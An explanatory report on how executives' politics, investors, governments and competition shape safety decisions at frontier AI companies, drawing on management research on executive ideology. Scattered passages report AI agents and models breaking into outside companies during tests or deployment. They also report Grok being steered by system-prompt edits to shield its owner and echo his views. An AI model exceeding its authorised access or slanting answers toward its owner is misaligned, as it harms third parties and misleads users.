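# How politics, money and public pressure shape safety and ethical decisions at frontier AI companies

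## Who makes safety decisions at AI companies, and what presses on them

The handful of companies known as frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. At each company, a small group of people decides how to train a model, when to release it and what customers may use it for. They face pressure from rivals, investors, governments, employees and the public, and they have political convictions of their own.

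OpenAI makes ChatGPT; Sam Altman is its chief executive and Greg Brockman its president. Seven co-founders set up Anthropic in 2021. It makes Claude; Dario Amodei is its chief executive and his sister Daniela its president. Google DeepMind, Google's AI arm, makes Gemini under Demis Hassabis. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes the Muse models under its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok.

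### What there is to decide

A safety decision is a choice about preventing serious harm from a model: whether to train, test, delay, restrict or release it. An ethical decision is a choice about which uses, customers and model behaviour a company will accept, even when all of them are lawful. The two overlap, but people settle them differently, because an engineer can test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, but no test can settle whether a company should sell to an army.

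The earliest decision is whether to start a training run. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values and intent), according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

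In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* includes the halt in a dated list of several episodes.

Companies also decide which uses of their models to permit, and they forbid others through contract terms or policies called usage restrictions. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about restrictions on military use. Developers can also restrict their own use of a model. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes this rule as a guard against AI improving its own successors without human intervention.

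AI companies also decide whether to disclose when something has gone wrong. Google revealed in September 2026 that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. Google disclosed this after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU.

Many developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which safeguards the company will require when a model reaches stated levels of the most dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. It also describes how several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, the kind of situation these policies are for. Most such measures are voluntary commitments,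 public promises that no law enforces and the company can change on its own, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal duties.

### Who can say no

Formally, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, or lets a subordinate decide. The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and whoever holds enough votes picks the board. This can be a very small group. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects most of the directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces parts of the design to Zuckerberg and Musk. Such votes work slowly because they change who sits on the board, and a model may be out by then. Anthropic's board also has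 a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October 2026 according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The power of such a committee depends on whether it may halt a release or only advise on one.

Management scholars use the term managerial discretion for the room all this leaves an executive. Wangrow, Schepker and Barker (2015), in *Managerial Discretion*, define it as the latitude of action available to a decision maker in a given situation. Put less formally, it is how far an executive can follow personal judgement before owners, rivals or the law intervene. The idea comes from a 1987 model by the management scholars Hambrick and Finkelstein, who traced discretion to three sources:

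- The industry. Discretion grows where products differ a great deal and the market is expanding. It shrinks where regulation is heavy or where competitors, suppliers and buyers are powerful.
- The organisation. Age, size and settled routines narrow an executive's options, and so does money already sunk into one course of action. Spare cash and talent widen them.
- The person. Two executives in the same seat will not see the same choices. Those who believe that outcomes depend on their own actions tend to take more risks and to copy competitors less.

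Under this model, a fast-growing market and mostly voluntary safety rules ought to give frontier AI executives unusual freedom. But the field is concentrated, which reduces that freedom, and companies have promised huge sums in advance for computers, which makes executives less free to leave them idle. In *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) found $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in the papers Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing.

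Nobody can calculate the net effect of these forces. Wangrow and colleagues found that few studies had tried to validate the concept of managerial discretion and that most looked only at the industry. *The concept of managerial discretion in corporate governance* goes further, stating that no tested measure covers all three sources of discretion. It is therefore safer to use the term to describe an executive's position than to treat it as a quantity.

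*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a blunter test, which counts only the people inside a company who can stop the training or deployment of a frontier system. It excludes anyone who may only recommend stopping, request a delay or publish concerns. The model is a rocket launch, where controllers answer station by station and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. Many people who work on safety at AI companies do not meet this test. OpenAI's researchers, for example, could voice their worries about GPT-6.1 Astra, but halting the rollout was the company's decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, and that each of these may be made with nobody in a position to object.

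As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues could see in October 2026, no frontier laboratory had described anyone outside the company who can stop anything it does. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a company's models and safety work, and it points to bank supervision as the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank's goodwill for pay, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product. An evaluator who has only access to the company and the right to publish can do none of this. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, and there may be private arrangements that public documents don't mention. A company could refute the claim by naming an outsider who has the power to stop it.

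The power to stop is also little use to someone who learns of a problem too late. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from their AI agents (systems that act over many steps without instruction at each one), but they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

### Three ways a pressure works

The pressures on these few people come from their own politics, competition, investors and financial targets, governments, employees, users and the public. Company structures, voluntary commitments and laws may limit these pressures or let them affect decisions. Any of these pressures can change what leaders want, what they stand to lose by choosing an option, or who makes the decision.

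Argument, experience or fear can change what leaders want. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a November 2026 post in which Altman called for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and admitted this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". If he meant it, something had changed his mind, and that could have happened without any change in financial or political pressure.

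A pressure can also change what a company gains or loses by acting on its leader's wishes, without changing the wishes themselves. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Each week of delay does more harm to a company's competitive position when its rivals are closer. A government contract, a fine or a staff walkout likewise makes the cautious option harder or easier to choose without ruling it out.

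The decision can also pass to someone else. Amodei has called for a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, WPXI reports. Under such a law, neither a chief executive's wishes nor what the company would lose by waiting would settle the matter. A founder's departure or a board's dismissal of a chief executive also changes who decides, but the decision stays inside the company.

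Anyone trying to influence these companies needs to know which of the three is at work. Persuading a chief executive achieves little if delay would lose the company too much ground to rivals. Reducing that loss won't help much either if the chief executive thinks the model is harmless. Some events have two effects at once, such as a stock-market listing, which gives new owners votes and also creates a daily share price that can move with every announcement.

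### Why causes are hard to show

Companies give flattering reasons for what they do. Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed its training run to hold itself to a higher standard, and that no incident had forced the delay. Altman holds that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the company's pause in training that September as coming "at a real competitive cost". All of this may be true, but a company with worse motives would publish the same statements, so readers cannot judge a company's motives from them.

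Companies also face several pressures at once. Anthropic announced the delay of its next model eleven days after its shares began trading, and a few weeks after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported growing criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally. Scripps News also cites Wall Street's expectations and an agreement with President Trump under which several companies promised to police themselves. Some of these pressures would push a company towards delay and others away from it, and an observer sees only their combined effect.

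Comparing companies doesn't help much either, because there are only about five leading frontier companies, whereas a researcher who studies hospitals can compare thousands. The five also react to one another, so they provide less evidence than five independent cases would. For example, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own test records for break-ins after OpenAI disclosed one.

### Four checks

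Four checks can still rule some explanations out and make others more likely.

The simplest is timing, because a cause has to precede its effect. The date that counts is the date of the decision, which may be well before the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already mentioned its delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. Events in November therefore can't have caused the original decision, though the prospect of a listing could have.

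Comparing companies that face the same pressure is the nearest thing to an experiment. During 2026, Anthropic and Google both learned that their models had broken into three organisations during tests, and both faced the same public alarm about such incidents. Anthropic announced its cases after reviewing its own records, while Google did so after a newspaper asked. Public alarm alone cannot explain that difference, which might come from internal habits, legal advice or when each company found out.

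An action is better evidence of a company's sincere motive if it actually hurts the company's interests. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's six-week delay did. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, so investors did not visibly treat the delay as a loss. But the whole rise can't be attributed to the announcement, because index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, as the blog Tech Trenches concedes. The blog's more damaging point is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, so outsiders can't measure what the company gave up.

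The last check is to look for documents not written for the public, such as internal emails, board minutes and testimony under oath. A prospectus falls in between. Anyone can read it, but it is written for investors, and false statements in it carry legal risk. Anthropic listed the delay there among its risk factors, warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic thus presented the delay to investors as a risk and, five weeks later, to everyone else as a mark of responsibility. Both accounts agree that Anthropic moved a training run, and that fact deserves more trust than either framing. Private records have their own slant, since executives may write emails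 with a future lawsuit in mind.

The following invented case uses all four. Northlake, an AI company, plans to release a model on 1 March. On 20 February it postpones the release until May, citing safety. Its employees believe their open letter forced the change.

The letter appeared on 12 February, and Northlake's release calendar still listed 1 March on 15 February, so the letter could have caused the postponement. The news that a rival's model had leaked customer data on 10 February could also have caused it. Two other companies faced the same news but had no letter from staff, and they released on schedule. This suggests that the letter was the cause rather than the leak, though two companies are a small sample. The postponement lost Northlake a $300 million contract that the model was ready to fulfil, so "safety" was probably not a cover for an unfinished product. The evidence so far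 is consistent with both the employees' account and Northlake's.

A year later, a lawsuit reveals board minutes showing that the chief executive told the directors the model was safe enough to release, but that sixty engineers would resign if it shipped. The letter caused the delay because the company risked losing those engineers, but it didn't change the chief executive's view of the danger. If the engineers had been easier to replace, the model would probably have been released on 1 March.

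## What research finds about executives' politics and company conduct

In the invented case, Northlake's chief executive judged the model safe enough to release, but another chief executive might have read the same test results as a warning. Management scholars explain such differences with upper echelons theory. Hambrick and Mason (1984) introduced it in *Upper Echelons*, proposing that top managers' backgrounds partly predict a company's strategic choices and performance.

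Executives at large companies can't take in everything that bears on a decision. Their experience, personality and values affect which facts they notice, how they interpret them and what they choose. Bekos and Chari (2026), in *Upper Echelons Theory*, trace this idea to bounded rationality, the theory that people decide with limited information and limited capacity to process it. Executives' politics can therefore affect their decisions even when they put the company first. Hutton, Jiang and Kumar (2014), in *Corporate Policies of Republican Managers*, point out that two managers who are both trying to maximise shareholder value may still see different risks and opportunities.

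An executive's values can affect what a company does only if the executive has the discretion to act on them. Hutton and her co-authors left banks and utilities out of their sample partly because regulation gives managers there less choice.

### Measuring politics from donations

Executives seldom answer researchers' questions about their ideology, but many give money to politicians. The US Federal Election Commission publishes the donor's name, employer and amount for donations above $200 to federal candidates and parties. Researchers match those records to lists of executives and use each person's donations to calculate an ideology score.

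*Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013) measures executives' politics from ten years of their political donations. Its index averages the Democratic share of four things: the number of donations, the dollars given, the years in which the executive gave, and the different recipients. Scores run from 0 (wholly Republican) to 1 (wholly Democratic).

Helen Marsh, an invented chief executive, gives $1,000 to a Republican candidate in year 1 and another $1,000 to the same candidate in year 3. In year 5 she gives $1,000 each to a second Republican and a Democrat. In year 7 she gives $16,000 to a Democratic party committee, and nothing after that.

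| What the share counts | Democratic part | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Dollars | $17,000 of $20,000 | 0.85 |
| Years with a donation | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Different recipients | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Average of the four | | 0.56 |

Marsh comes out slightly left of center, but other researchers' measures would place her elsewhere. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky (2012), in *Are Red or Blue Companies More Likely to go Green?*, count only dollars, which makes her a firm Democrat at 0.85. Hutton and colleagues take the two-year election cycles in which a manager donated and calculate the share in which all the money went to Republicans. Marsh gave only to Republicans in two of four cycles, so she scores 0.5, which makes her more Republican than the average chief executive in their sample, who scores 0.3.

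Few executives are as hard to place as Marsh. About 71% of the donors in Hutton's sample gave to only one party, and the three methods largely agree about them. Non-donors are a bigger problem, because four in five managers in that sample made no donation. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky score non-donors at 0.5, the middle of the scale, while Hutton and her co-authors give them 0, the same score as a lifelong Democrat. Both teams report that their results hold when they drop non-donors.

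Hutton's team also compared the scores with the party that 640 chief executives had publicly stated. The correlation between the team's Republican index and stated party was 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Donations are therefore an informative but quite noisy measure of an executive's politics. Random noise usually makes a real effect look smaller than it is.

### Social responsibility

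Most of this research concerns corporate social responsibility, meaning what a company does for its workers, its neighbours and the environment beyond what law and profit require. Chin and colleagues studied 249 chief executives and found that companies led by more liberal ones did more in this area. The difference was larger where the chief executive had more power, as upper echelons theory predicts.

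Liberal chief executives kept their corporate social responsibility programmes going through poor years while conservative ones cut theirs back, according to the extract in Social Science Space's *Left, Right and CSR* (2013). The researchers called the conservatives "fair weather supporters". Support that lasts through a bad year is better evidence of a leader's values than support that appears only when there is money to spare.

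Di Giuli and Kostovetsky had a much larger sample, the 3,000 biggest listed American companies from 2003 to 2009. They took their responsibility scores from the ratings firm KLD, which marks a company on dozens of good practices ("strengths") and bad ones ("concerns"). They compared companies after allowing for industry, size, profitability, home state and other differences. A company whose chief executive had given only to Democrats scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than one whose chief executive had given only to Republicans. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average.)

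That gap is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the Democratic-led company in a randomly chosen pair would score higher about 54 times in 100. The gap was similar for outside directors. A company where three-quarters of the outside directors were Democrats scored about 0.17 standard deviations higher than one where a quarter were.

Overall, politics, in a measure that includes the home state's voting as well as the leaders' donations, affected strengths about twice as much as concerns. Strengths are mostly programmes that an executive can start by spending money, such as childcare or pollution prevention, while concerns are mostly outcomes, such as an oil spill. The effect was strongest in mid-sized companies and too weak to distinguish from chance in the largest fifth. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky suggest that big, visible companies gain enough from a good reputation to run such programmes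 whoever is in charge, while small ones cannot afford them. The leaders' own preferences, they think, "break the tie" in mid-sized companies, where costs and benefits are close.

In the published version of their paper, Di Giuli and Kostovetsky estimate that Democratic-leaning companies spent $20 million a year more on social responsibility than Republican-leaning ones, or roughly 10% of net income. They inferred this figure from the link between responsibility scores and overhead costs, without observing the spending directly. The estimate compares companies far apart on the political scale.

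They then followed the share prices of companies in the S&P 500 index from 1991 to 2009. Shareholders earned about 1.2% less over the year after a company added one strength, while a change in concerns made no difference. If these programmes had paid for themselves, executives of either party would have had a commercial reason to adopt them. The lower returns suggest that some leaders were paying for something they valued. But the test covers every company that changed its programmes, whatever its leaders' politics, so it does not show that the politically motivated programmes lost money.

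*The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019) studied 751 American chief executives and counted good and bad company conduct separately. It found that companies with more liberal chief executives had more good conduct and less bad conduct. However, some studies have found that a chief executive's politics do not predict a company's responsibility scores.

### Debt, investment and research

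The parties argue about the issues that responsibility programmes address, so political values are more obviously relevant there than in borrowing and investment. Hutton and colleagues nevertheless expected Republican managers to be more cautious with money, because psychologists have linked political conservatism to a dislike of uncertainty and loss. They scored the politics of the five best-paid executives at each company from 1992 to 2008, giving the top earner the most weight.

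Executive teams that leaned more Republican ran their companies more cautiously. For each standard deviation towards the Republican end of the index, a company carried 2.6% less debt than the average, invested 2.4% less in physical assets and spent 10% less on research and development. These companies were also more profitable, though Hutton and her co-authors warn that lower investment may hurt growth later.

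They also used two shocks, the attacks of September 2001 and the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Every company faced the same sudden uncertainty, so differences in how they responded are more likely to come from the people in charge. In the first two quarters after the 2001 attacks, companies with strongly Republican chief executives cut investment by 0.76 percentage points a quarter more than other companies did, which is about 14% of their usual investment at an annual rate. After Lehman fell, the extra cut was about half as large, and it had faded by the fourth quarter.

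More recent research is consistent with the view that conservative executives put shareholders first. Bayat and Goergen (2025) studied S&P 500 companies from 1997 to 2019 and found that those with conservative chief executives were more likely to pay dividends, paid larger ones, and bought back more shares.

### The politics of staff and of the executive team

*Red, blue, and purple firms* (Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick, 2017) used employees' political donations to measure the politics of the workforce at Fortune 500 companies, and found that it also predicted advances in social responsibility. The link was stronger where few competitors had social responsibility programmes, where the company depended heavily on skilled people, and where the chief executive had been with the company for a long time.

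However, *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?*, written for the business school CEIBS, found that employees gave almost three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates. Some of the apparent influence of staff may therefore be the chief executive's indirect influence. Companies may also attract people who already agree with their leader.

Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura, in *The Political Polarization of Corporate America* (2022), used voter registration records instead of donations and found that executives on the same team were increasingly likely to share a party. Hudson's study of how teams come to agree, *Selection or Socialization* (2025), found that executives drift towards their chief executive's politics, but found only weak evidence that companies choose them for their ideology.

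Lee, Lee and Nagarajan (2014) found that outside directors monitor a chief executive less effectively when they share the executive's party. Wintoki (2020) attributes this to loyalty within a group. Such a board may be less inclined to question a decision, even if it has full legal power to stop it.

### Whether the leader's politics are the cause

All these patterns could arise even if chief executives changed nothing at their companies. A board that wants low debt may hire a cautious person who happens to be a Republican. The company would have been cautious anyway, and the new chief executive's politics would only reflect the board's existing preference. Lee (2019), in *The Effect of CEO Political Ideology on Executive Succession*, proposed a version of this in which boards turn to conservatives after a failure of competence and to liberals after a breach of integrity. If that is right,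 a scandal might lead a company both to hire a liberal chief executive and to do more good works.

Di Giuli and Kostovetsky checked whether companies with high responsibility scores went on to hire more Democratic chief executives from outside, and found almost no relation. In a stricter test, they followed the same companies over time to see whether scores changed when the leaders' politics did. The estimates pointed in the expected direction, but only the one for outside directors was even marginally distinguishable from chance. They attribute this to the short period, seven years in which scores barely changed. They may be right, but their central claim still rests mainly on comparisons between different companies.

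They also tried to isolate the part of a company's politics that its conduct could not have caused, using the voting record of the state where the founder went to college. Few students choose a college with a socially responsible company in mind. Politics predicted responsibility in this test too, except when they measured politics by the chief executive's donations alone. College may shape a founder's values in ways unrelated to party, so this test doesn't settle the matter either.

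The evidence on debt is better, because Hutton and colleagues could study 2,060 changes of chief executive. When a strongly Republican chief executive replaced one who was not, debt fell by 1.3 percentage points as a share of the company's assets. The fall was similar when they excluded companies that had been doing badly. Cases where the old chief executive died are the cleanest test, because the board didn't choose the timing, though it still chose the successor. Debt fell by more in those cases, but there were only 69 of them, so the result could have been chance. Hutton and colleagues also found that Republican managers tend to work at like-minded companies and to stay among them when they change jobs. Selection is therefore part of the explanation, and the shocks of 2001 and 2008 are the strongest reason to think it isn't all of it.

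Another objection is that executives may donate to gain access, whatever their beliefs. A solar-panel maker could back Democrats for the subsidies. Hutton and her co-authors reply that companies seeking favours usually give to both parties through their political action committees, whereas most managers give to one party and stay well below the legal limits. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky used share-price rises after Republican election victories as a sign of which companies stood to gain. They found almost no relation between those rises and the donations of the companies' leaders.

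These replies are convincing for gifts of a few thousand dollars made up to 2009. Since 2010, American donors have been able to give unlimited sums to super PACs (independent campaign groups). A gift of several million dollars from someone whose company needs government contracts is harder to interpret as simply an expression of belief.

The responsibility scores also have problems. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky describe KLD's ratings, which the firm bases on press reports, surveys and site visits, as a "black box". They calculate a company's total score by adding one point for each strength and subtracting one for each concern, regardless of how much each matters. A company that starts a generous giving programme and pays a fine for pollution therefore keeps the same score. A researcher who gave pollution much more weight than charitable giving would rank companies differently and might find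 a different relation to politics.

### What could carry over to AI companies

Upper echelons theory should apply to frontier AI companies at least as well as to the companies in these studies. The evidence about their models is often ambiguous, which leaves executives room to interpret it. Some of their founders also hold most of the votes, and Chin and colleagues found that values matter more when the chief executive is powerful. The findings on employees should apply too, since AI companies depend on a small number of highly skilled people.

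At mid-sized companies, leaders' preferences decided between options that were otherwise about equal. The more cautious conclusion is that a leader's values are most likely to determine whether a company adopts a safeguard when the safeguard costs about as much as it brings in. The leader's politics should matter less if a delay would lose the company its position in the market, or if customers already demand the safeguard.

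The direction of the effects is much less likely to hold for AI safety decisions. Political donations predict corporate social responsibility because the American parties disagree about it. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky cite a 2007 survey in which 96% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans thought Congress should ensure that companies address social issues. The parties may not be similarly divided on whether to delay a powerful model. A single left-right score also hides combinations such as support for free markets and fear of AI.

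Financial caution is also not the same as caution about safety, because low debt protects a company's owners, while many safety decisions protect people with no stake in the company. Republican managers in Hutton's sample spent less on research on average, but anyone who chooses to run a frontier AI company has accepted enormous research spending and is unlikely to resemble that average.

Social responsibility scores are least useful for judging the most important decisions, which are those meant to prevent a rare disaster. A rating can reflect an accident only after it happens. Suppose a careless company has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. Over seven years, the length of Di Giuli and Kostovetsky's main sample, the careless company has about a 93% chance of avoiding a disaster and the careful one about 99%. In most such periods neither company would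 have a disaster, so a rating based on outcomes would not show which was safer. A rating based on programmes might be higher for the careless company if it published more policies.

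## The politics of AI company leaders

The essays, testimony and posts of frontier AI company leaders reveal more about their politics than a score based on their donations would. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier, Musk had signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months, and Zuckerberg signed neither document.

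### Altman on regulation

Altman first testified to the US Senate on 16 May 2023. He wrote in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* that rules that encourage safety were "essential". Under questioning he went further and proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence.

Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) added a proposal for an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. OpenAI also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. It wanted to exempt models below a high capability threshold from licences and audits. Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, still feared that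 licensing would shut many of them out, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in D.C* (2024).

Altman had reversed his position by 8 May 2025, when he told a Senate hearing on competition with China that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He still wanted light federal rules, but opposed a separate regime in every state. Over the previous two years, OpenAI had come to have far more revenue to lose from a refused licence, President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled American ones. Any of these changes could explain the reversal even if Altman's view of the danger had stayed the same.

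He changed his position again in 2026. In September he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 30 November he and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that could loosen as safety techniques improve. They also wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

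Altman and Brockman set no figure for any limit and named nobody to enforce one. In 2023 Altman had described an agency and the powers it should have, so the later proposal is more ambitious about what to restrict but much vaguer about who would do it. The day after the essay appeared, Altman told an Amazon conference that AI progress would keep accelerating through 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). This is consistent with his statement in September that pacing does not mean stopping, but he emphasized very different things to customers and lawmakers.

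This second turn began in September, before the Democrats won the congressional elections of 3 November, but the prospect of their victory might have caused it. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described an industry already bracing for a Democratic Congress. Two events that summer also fit the timing. In June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its GPT-5.6 model, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reported that executives who had paid for deregulation then began asking for formal rules in place of improvised orders. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The White House's request made formal rules look better for business, while the break-in could have changed Altman's view of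 the risk. His public statements are consistent with either explanation.

### The other four on rules and China

Amodei has called for increasingly strict laws. In a *New York Times* essay of June 2025, he opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and asked for a national rule requiring companies to publish their safety practices. By November 2026, he wanted a law that could block model training. He also wanted federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that complied to remain liable for harm, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

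Hassabis told the *Guardian* in October 2023 that governments should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. He suggested starting with a scientific panel like the one on climate and eventually building something like the nuclear inspectorate. Zuckerberg argued in a July 2024 essay that open-source AI would be safer because more people could examine it. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Musk founded xAI the same year he signed the call for a pause. By September 2026 he had joined Amodei and Altman in asking for more government oversight, and Trump was leading the opposition to them, according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026).

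The leaders disagree about how to respond to China. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI and deny its adversaries chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a halt to AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Yet he has also criticised officials for treating the contest "like two companies fighting for a market", according to Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI’s economic impact* (2025). Zuckerberg argued for open models on the grounds that Chinese spies could steal closed ones anyway. Musk told two members of Congress in 2023 that China was on "team humanity" and would cooperate on regulation, but admitted that he had business interests there.

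Each of these views suits the leader's company. Anthropic sells closed models and does not sell them in China, Meta was giving its models away, and Musk's carmaker Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai. The match alone does not show whether a leader chose the business to fit his beliefs or adjusted his beliefs to fit the business.

### Military work and party politics

The companies became more willing to do military work in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI deleted a general ban on military uses from its policy in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic agreed to supply its own models to them through the contractor Palantir. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, although he had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. By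 July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

Leaders with very different politics reached similar positions within 18 months. A shared pressure, such as government demand or fear of China, explains this better than their separate convictions do. Anthropic differed in keeping two limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Jerusalem Post identifies those limits as the cause of the company's break with the government in 2026.

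AI company leaders differ in their party politics. Amodei publicly supported Kamala Harris for president in 2024 and then stayed away from White House technology events, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Altman had long given to Democrats, but he donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration and in July 2025 called himself "politically homeless". Zuckerberg endorsed nobody in 2024. Meta also gave $1 million to the inauguration, and in January 2025 he ended its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States, describing the election as a cultural tipping point. Hassabis, who is British and works in London, has said little about American parties.

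Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to elect Trump. They quarrelled in 2025, but Musk spent even more on Republicans in 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts the sum above $445 million, while The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026) estimates it at $474 million.

### Musk and Grok's instructions

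A developer can steer a chatbot with a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before each conversation. Changing it takes minutes and needs no retraining, so an owner's opinion can reach every user the same day.

In February 2025 users of xAI's Grok found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive withdrew the instruction and blamed a new employee for it. On 14 May Grok began to bring up the claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Musk, who grew up there, had often promoted the claim. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, but did not name the person. It also began to publish Grok's prompts.

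In June Musk called one of Grok's answers about political violence a "major fail" and promised to work on it. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. Within days xAI had instructed Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims and later apologised, blaming a separate update that had been live for 16 hours. That update included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

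The timing of changes to Grok's answers suggests that Musk influenced them. On 10 July 2025, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, he apologised for the "idiotic" answer and promised a fix by morning. The next day Grok named low birth rates instead, a subject he often raises. The *New York Times* asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions and reported that September that xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them by 11 July.

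Comparison with other companies supports the same conclusion. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic faced the same conservative complaints about "woke" AI, and none of them is known to have given its chatbot a similar instruction. The consequences for xAI are less informative. The episode embarrassed the company, and a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, but the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI a week later, and some customers may have wanted an irreverent chatbot.

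The published prompts are the best evidence because they are the instructions themselves and do not depend on anyone's account of a motive. Messages between Musk and his engineers would show who ordered each line, but they are not public. Grok's answers may not always have resulted from an order. Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a contested question, although its published prompt did not tell it to. xAI said the model knew who had built it and had tried to match the company's opinions. The company added an instruction to reach independent conclusions.

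Musk's views therefore very probably helped cause the July changes. Their role in the May incident is less certain, because an employee could have acted alone to please or embarrass him.

### Whether models share their makers' outlook

Buyl and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across the industry in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024). They asked a wide range of models from several countries to describe about 4,000 political figures, without mentioning politics or inviting a judgement. Each model then rated how favourably its description portrayed the person. This method avoids a weakness of political questionnaires, which a model may refuse to answer or recognise as a test.

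Western models rated figures associated with liberal democratic values more favourably than non-Western models did. The same model's ratings also varied by language. American models differed among themselves, most clearly over progressive values, and Google's Gemini rated figures who held those values especially favourably.

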